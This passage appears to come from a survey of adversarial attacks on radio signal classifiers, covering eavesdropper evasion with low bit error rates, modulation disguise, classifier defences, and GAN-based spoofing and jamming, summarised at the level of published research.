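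### Paying with speed

Most radio links use error correction, which adds redundant bits so the receiver can repair some errors. DelVecchio and colleagues used a Hamming (7,4) code, which turns every four data bits into seven and can repair any single error among the seven. They also ran the code during training, so the communication loss counted only the errors that remained after repair.

For QPSK, this combination reached a bit error rate of 1 in 1,000 with roughly 1.5 to 2 dB less signal-to-noise ratio than an uncoded link whose attack network had trained without the code. Part of that gain comes from the code itself. When both links used the code and only the training differed, communication still improved by roughly 25%, though the eavesdropper's accuracy rose slightly over part of the range. The network had apparently learned to put its changes where the code could correct the resulting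 errors, although it was given no description of how the code worked.

Hameed and colleagues studied the downside of this redundancy more directly. Their transmitter chose among eight modulation types and limited the perturbation to about 7% of the signal's energy, or $R = 11.5$. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, this cut the eavesdropper's accuracy on QPSK from 99.6% to 7%, but on BPSK only from 100% to 76%. Flowers's group had cut accuracy on BPSK to about 0%, but with a perturbation nearly six times as powerful. Random noise of the same size barely affected the eavesdropper.

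The basic attack raised the bit error rate severely for QAM64, which has 64 symbols. Hameed and colleagues therefore tried two attacks that take bit errors into account. One maximises the classifier's loss minus $\lambda$ times the bit error rate. To estimate how the error rate changes, it nudges the signal in random directions, decodes the results and counts the errors. The other estimates the direction $d$ in which the error rate rises fastest and removes that part from each gradient step $g$:

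$$g' = g - (g \cdot d)\, d$$

If $g$ is (3, 4) and $d$ is (1, 0), the step becomes (0, 4). To a first approximation, moving the signal this way leaves the error rate unchanged. At signal-to-noise ratios of 12 dB and above, both methods fooled the eavesdropper about as well as the basic attack and caused far fewer bit errors, though still more than unaltered QAM64.

These results are for a code rate of 2/3, meaning that two of every three transmitted bits carry data. Lowering the rate to 1/2 makes the same message take a third longer to send, but in the tests QAM64 then had no bit errors at signal-to-noise ratios of 16 dB and above, and the eavesdropper's accuracy also fell.

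Hameed and colleagues also improved the eavesdropper by training its network on signals at 21 noise levels, starting with the cleanest and gradually adding noisier ones. It then identified the modulation more than 60% of the time, even against an idealised attack that used the exact noise at the eavesdropper. Stronger perturbations lowered its accuracy again. They caused many more bit errors at a code rate of 2/3 but not at 1/2, so a transmitter facing a better eavesdropper can keep its message intact by sending more slowly.

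### Perturbations that a filter removes

An attack can keep the bit error rate low and still fail to reach the eavesdropper's classifier. DelVecchio, Arndorfer and Headley (2020) report in *Investigating a Spectral Deception Loss Metric for Training Machine Learning-based Evasion Attacks* that earlier communications-aware attacks tended to put the perturbation outside the signal's own frequency band. There it does little harm to the receiver, but an eavesdropper can filter it out, and the odd spectrum may reveal the attack. They liken keeping the spectrum normal to keeping an image natural-looking.

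They replaced the power loss with one that compares the perturbation's frequencies with the signal's. The version that kept the perturbation most tightly in band also caused many more bit errors. Giving communication more weight in training reduced the errors but made evasion less effective.

*Dual-Domain Constraints* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an eavesdropper's filter weakens adversarial perturbations. The tests used 26 modulation types and perturbations with 1% of the signal's power. Without a filter, FGSM made the classifier mislabel 91.88% of the signals it had identified correctly. When the eavesdropper filtered out everything beyond the signal's band, FGSM's success rate dropped to 41.08%. The success rate of the paper's own method, which applies the filter to the gradient at every step, fell only from 92.84% to 90.17%.

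Any disturbance inside the band also passes through the friendly receiver's filter, so the bit error rate matters even more here. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the perturbation must not harm communication, but they report no bit error rates. They show that the attack achieves its secondary goal of fooling the eavesdropper, but they do not test whether it meets the primary goal of delivering the message.

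### Disguising the modulation

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Secure Communication via Modulation Order Confusion*, object that adversarial perturbations inevitably affect the receiver's bit error rate and have limited effect on classifiers that use hand-designed features. They instead disguise one modulation as another. To make QPSK look like QAM16, the transmitter replaces each QPSK symbol with one of the four QAM16 symbols in the same quadrant, chosen at random. The receiver is given this rule, so it only has to identify the quadrant to recover the original symbol.

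When the transmitter chose all four symbols equally often, the accuracy of four neural-network classifiers fell to zero as the signal became clearer. This disguise requires no knowledge of the eavesdropper, whereas FGSM needs the gradient of a particular network. However, its bit error rate was higher than ordinary QPSK's, though lower than ordinary QAM16's. It also requires a receiver that knows the rule, although Wang and Wang describe versions for several antennas that work with an ordinary receiver.

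It is debatable whether this counts as fooling the classifier. A signal that uses all 16 symbols equally often has the pattern of QAM16, which the network identifies correctly. The network is wrong only about how much information each symbol carries.

Another option is to alter the preamble, a known sequence that a transmitter sends before the data so a receiver can measure how the channel distorts the signal. *DeepGuard* (2025) optimises a change to the preamble so that an eavesdropper misjudges the channel and decodes the data badly. Limits on the change in strength and phase protect the legitimate receiver.

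### Recent defences for the classifier

In *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*, Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic (2026) protect a modulation classifier by replacing its internal features with entries from a learned list. A small perturbation has no effect if the features still map to the same entries. They report much better resistance to white-box attacks, but replacing features can also hide useful gradients from an attack, as Fort and Lakshminarayanan's layered image classifier did. They studied attackers who tamper with stored signals rather than transmit them, so the attacks did not need to keep the bit error rate low.

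Other eavesdroppers want to know which device is transmitting. They can identify it by the traces that small manufacturing flaws leave in its signal, a method called radio fingerprinting. Yuan and Sahay (2025), in *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting*, gave the eavesdropper a network that analyses how the signal's frequencies change over time. On real Wi-Fi signals, it identified trusted devices about as well as the intended receiver could, despite perturbations that the transmitter had built against a different network. The transmitter didn't know about this defence, and one that did could design its perturbations against the new network.

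### When the fabricated signal is the aim

Some radio attackers have no message to protect, such as a spoofer who wants a receiver to accept their signal as someone else's. *Generative Adversarial Network for Wireless Signal Spoofing* (Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu, 2019) simulates a receiver that uses a network to check whether a signal comes from a particular legitimate transmitter. The network classifies each signal using four QPSK symbols, or eight bits.

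The network accepted only 7.9% of the random signals the attacker sent, while the maxout digit classifier that Goodfellow's group tested labelled 98% of noise images as digits. A likely reason is that the radio classifier has a class for signals from anyone else and was trained on random signals, among others.

Recording a genuine signal and sending it again worked 36.2% of the time. A replay is an imperfect copy because it changes the phase that reaches the receiver. For a genuine signal, that phase is the sum of the symbol's phase, a shift from the transmitting device and a shift from the path through the air. A replay adds shifts from the attacker's device and from two new paths.

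To do better, the attacker used a generative adversarial network, which trains two neural networks against each other. One network belongs to the attacker's transmitter, and the other belongs to a partner close to the target receiver. They repeat these steps:

1. The transmitter sends a synthetic signal with a flag that identifies it as fake.
2. The partner trains its network to tell the fakes from genuine signals.
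3. The partner reports its guesses to the transmitter.
4. The transmitter adjusts its own network to cause more wrong guesses.

The resulting signals fooled the target receiver 76.2% of the time. Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Network in the Air*, raised the rate to 88.6% with two antennas at the attacker's transmitter and to 100% with four. More antennas at the target receiver made the attack harder. As with images, adding a class for everything else stopped most random inputs but not optimised ones.

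Spoofing is close to making a fooling image, because the attacker can send anything that produces the desired label. But the spoofer's signals must be statistically similar to genuine ones, while a fooling image doesn't have to look anything like the pictures in its class.

These were simulations, and real surroundings can be harder. In *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting* (2025), a network trained to imitate a device's raw IQ samples could not learn reliably when signals reached the receiver by several paths. Imitating features that change less with the surroundings worked better.

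Jammers also have no message of their own, but they must add their perturbation to someone else's signal without knowing that signal in advance. In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*, Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021) trained a generator to produce many perturbations, each designed to work on any signal. Even when the receiver tried to subtract the perturbation, the attack cut a modulation classifier's accuracy from 69% to 23%, while a single fixed perturbation cut it only to 67%. A jammer is limited by its power and, to stay hidden, must also make its perturbation resemble natural noise.

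A spoofer may still need to deliver a message after getting past the check, such as a command to a device on the network. In that case, the bit error rate matters even though the whole signal is fabricated. Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026) designed such an attack in *Replicating the Signature*. From a captured Bluetooth signal, a neural network estimates eight imperfections of the target device, such as a slight error in its frequency. The attacker then builds a new signal that combines these imperfections with bits of its own choice. An optional last stage refines the signal with 200 gradient steps, kept small to avoid adding bit errors. Ordinary perturbations could also make one device pass for another, but only by making the message harder to decode.

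The table compares attacks that start from noise, attacks that must keep a picture recognisable, and a transmitter's attack on an eavesdropper.

| | Noise-start attack | Perceptual attack | Radio evasion attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random noise or a blank canvas | A real picture | A signal that already carries a message |
| Primary goal | A confident label from the classifier | People still recognise the picture | The friendly receiver decodes the message |
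| Secondary goal | None | The classifier gets the picture wrong | The eavesdropper gets the modulation wrong |
| Limit | The range of valid pixel values | The size of the change, usually a norm | The perturbation's share of the power, and the bit error rate |
| Measure of success | Confidence in the target class, for an image in which people see none of the classes | The classifier's error rate on pictures that people still label correctly | The eavesdropper's accuracy at a given bit error rate |
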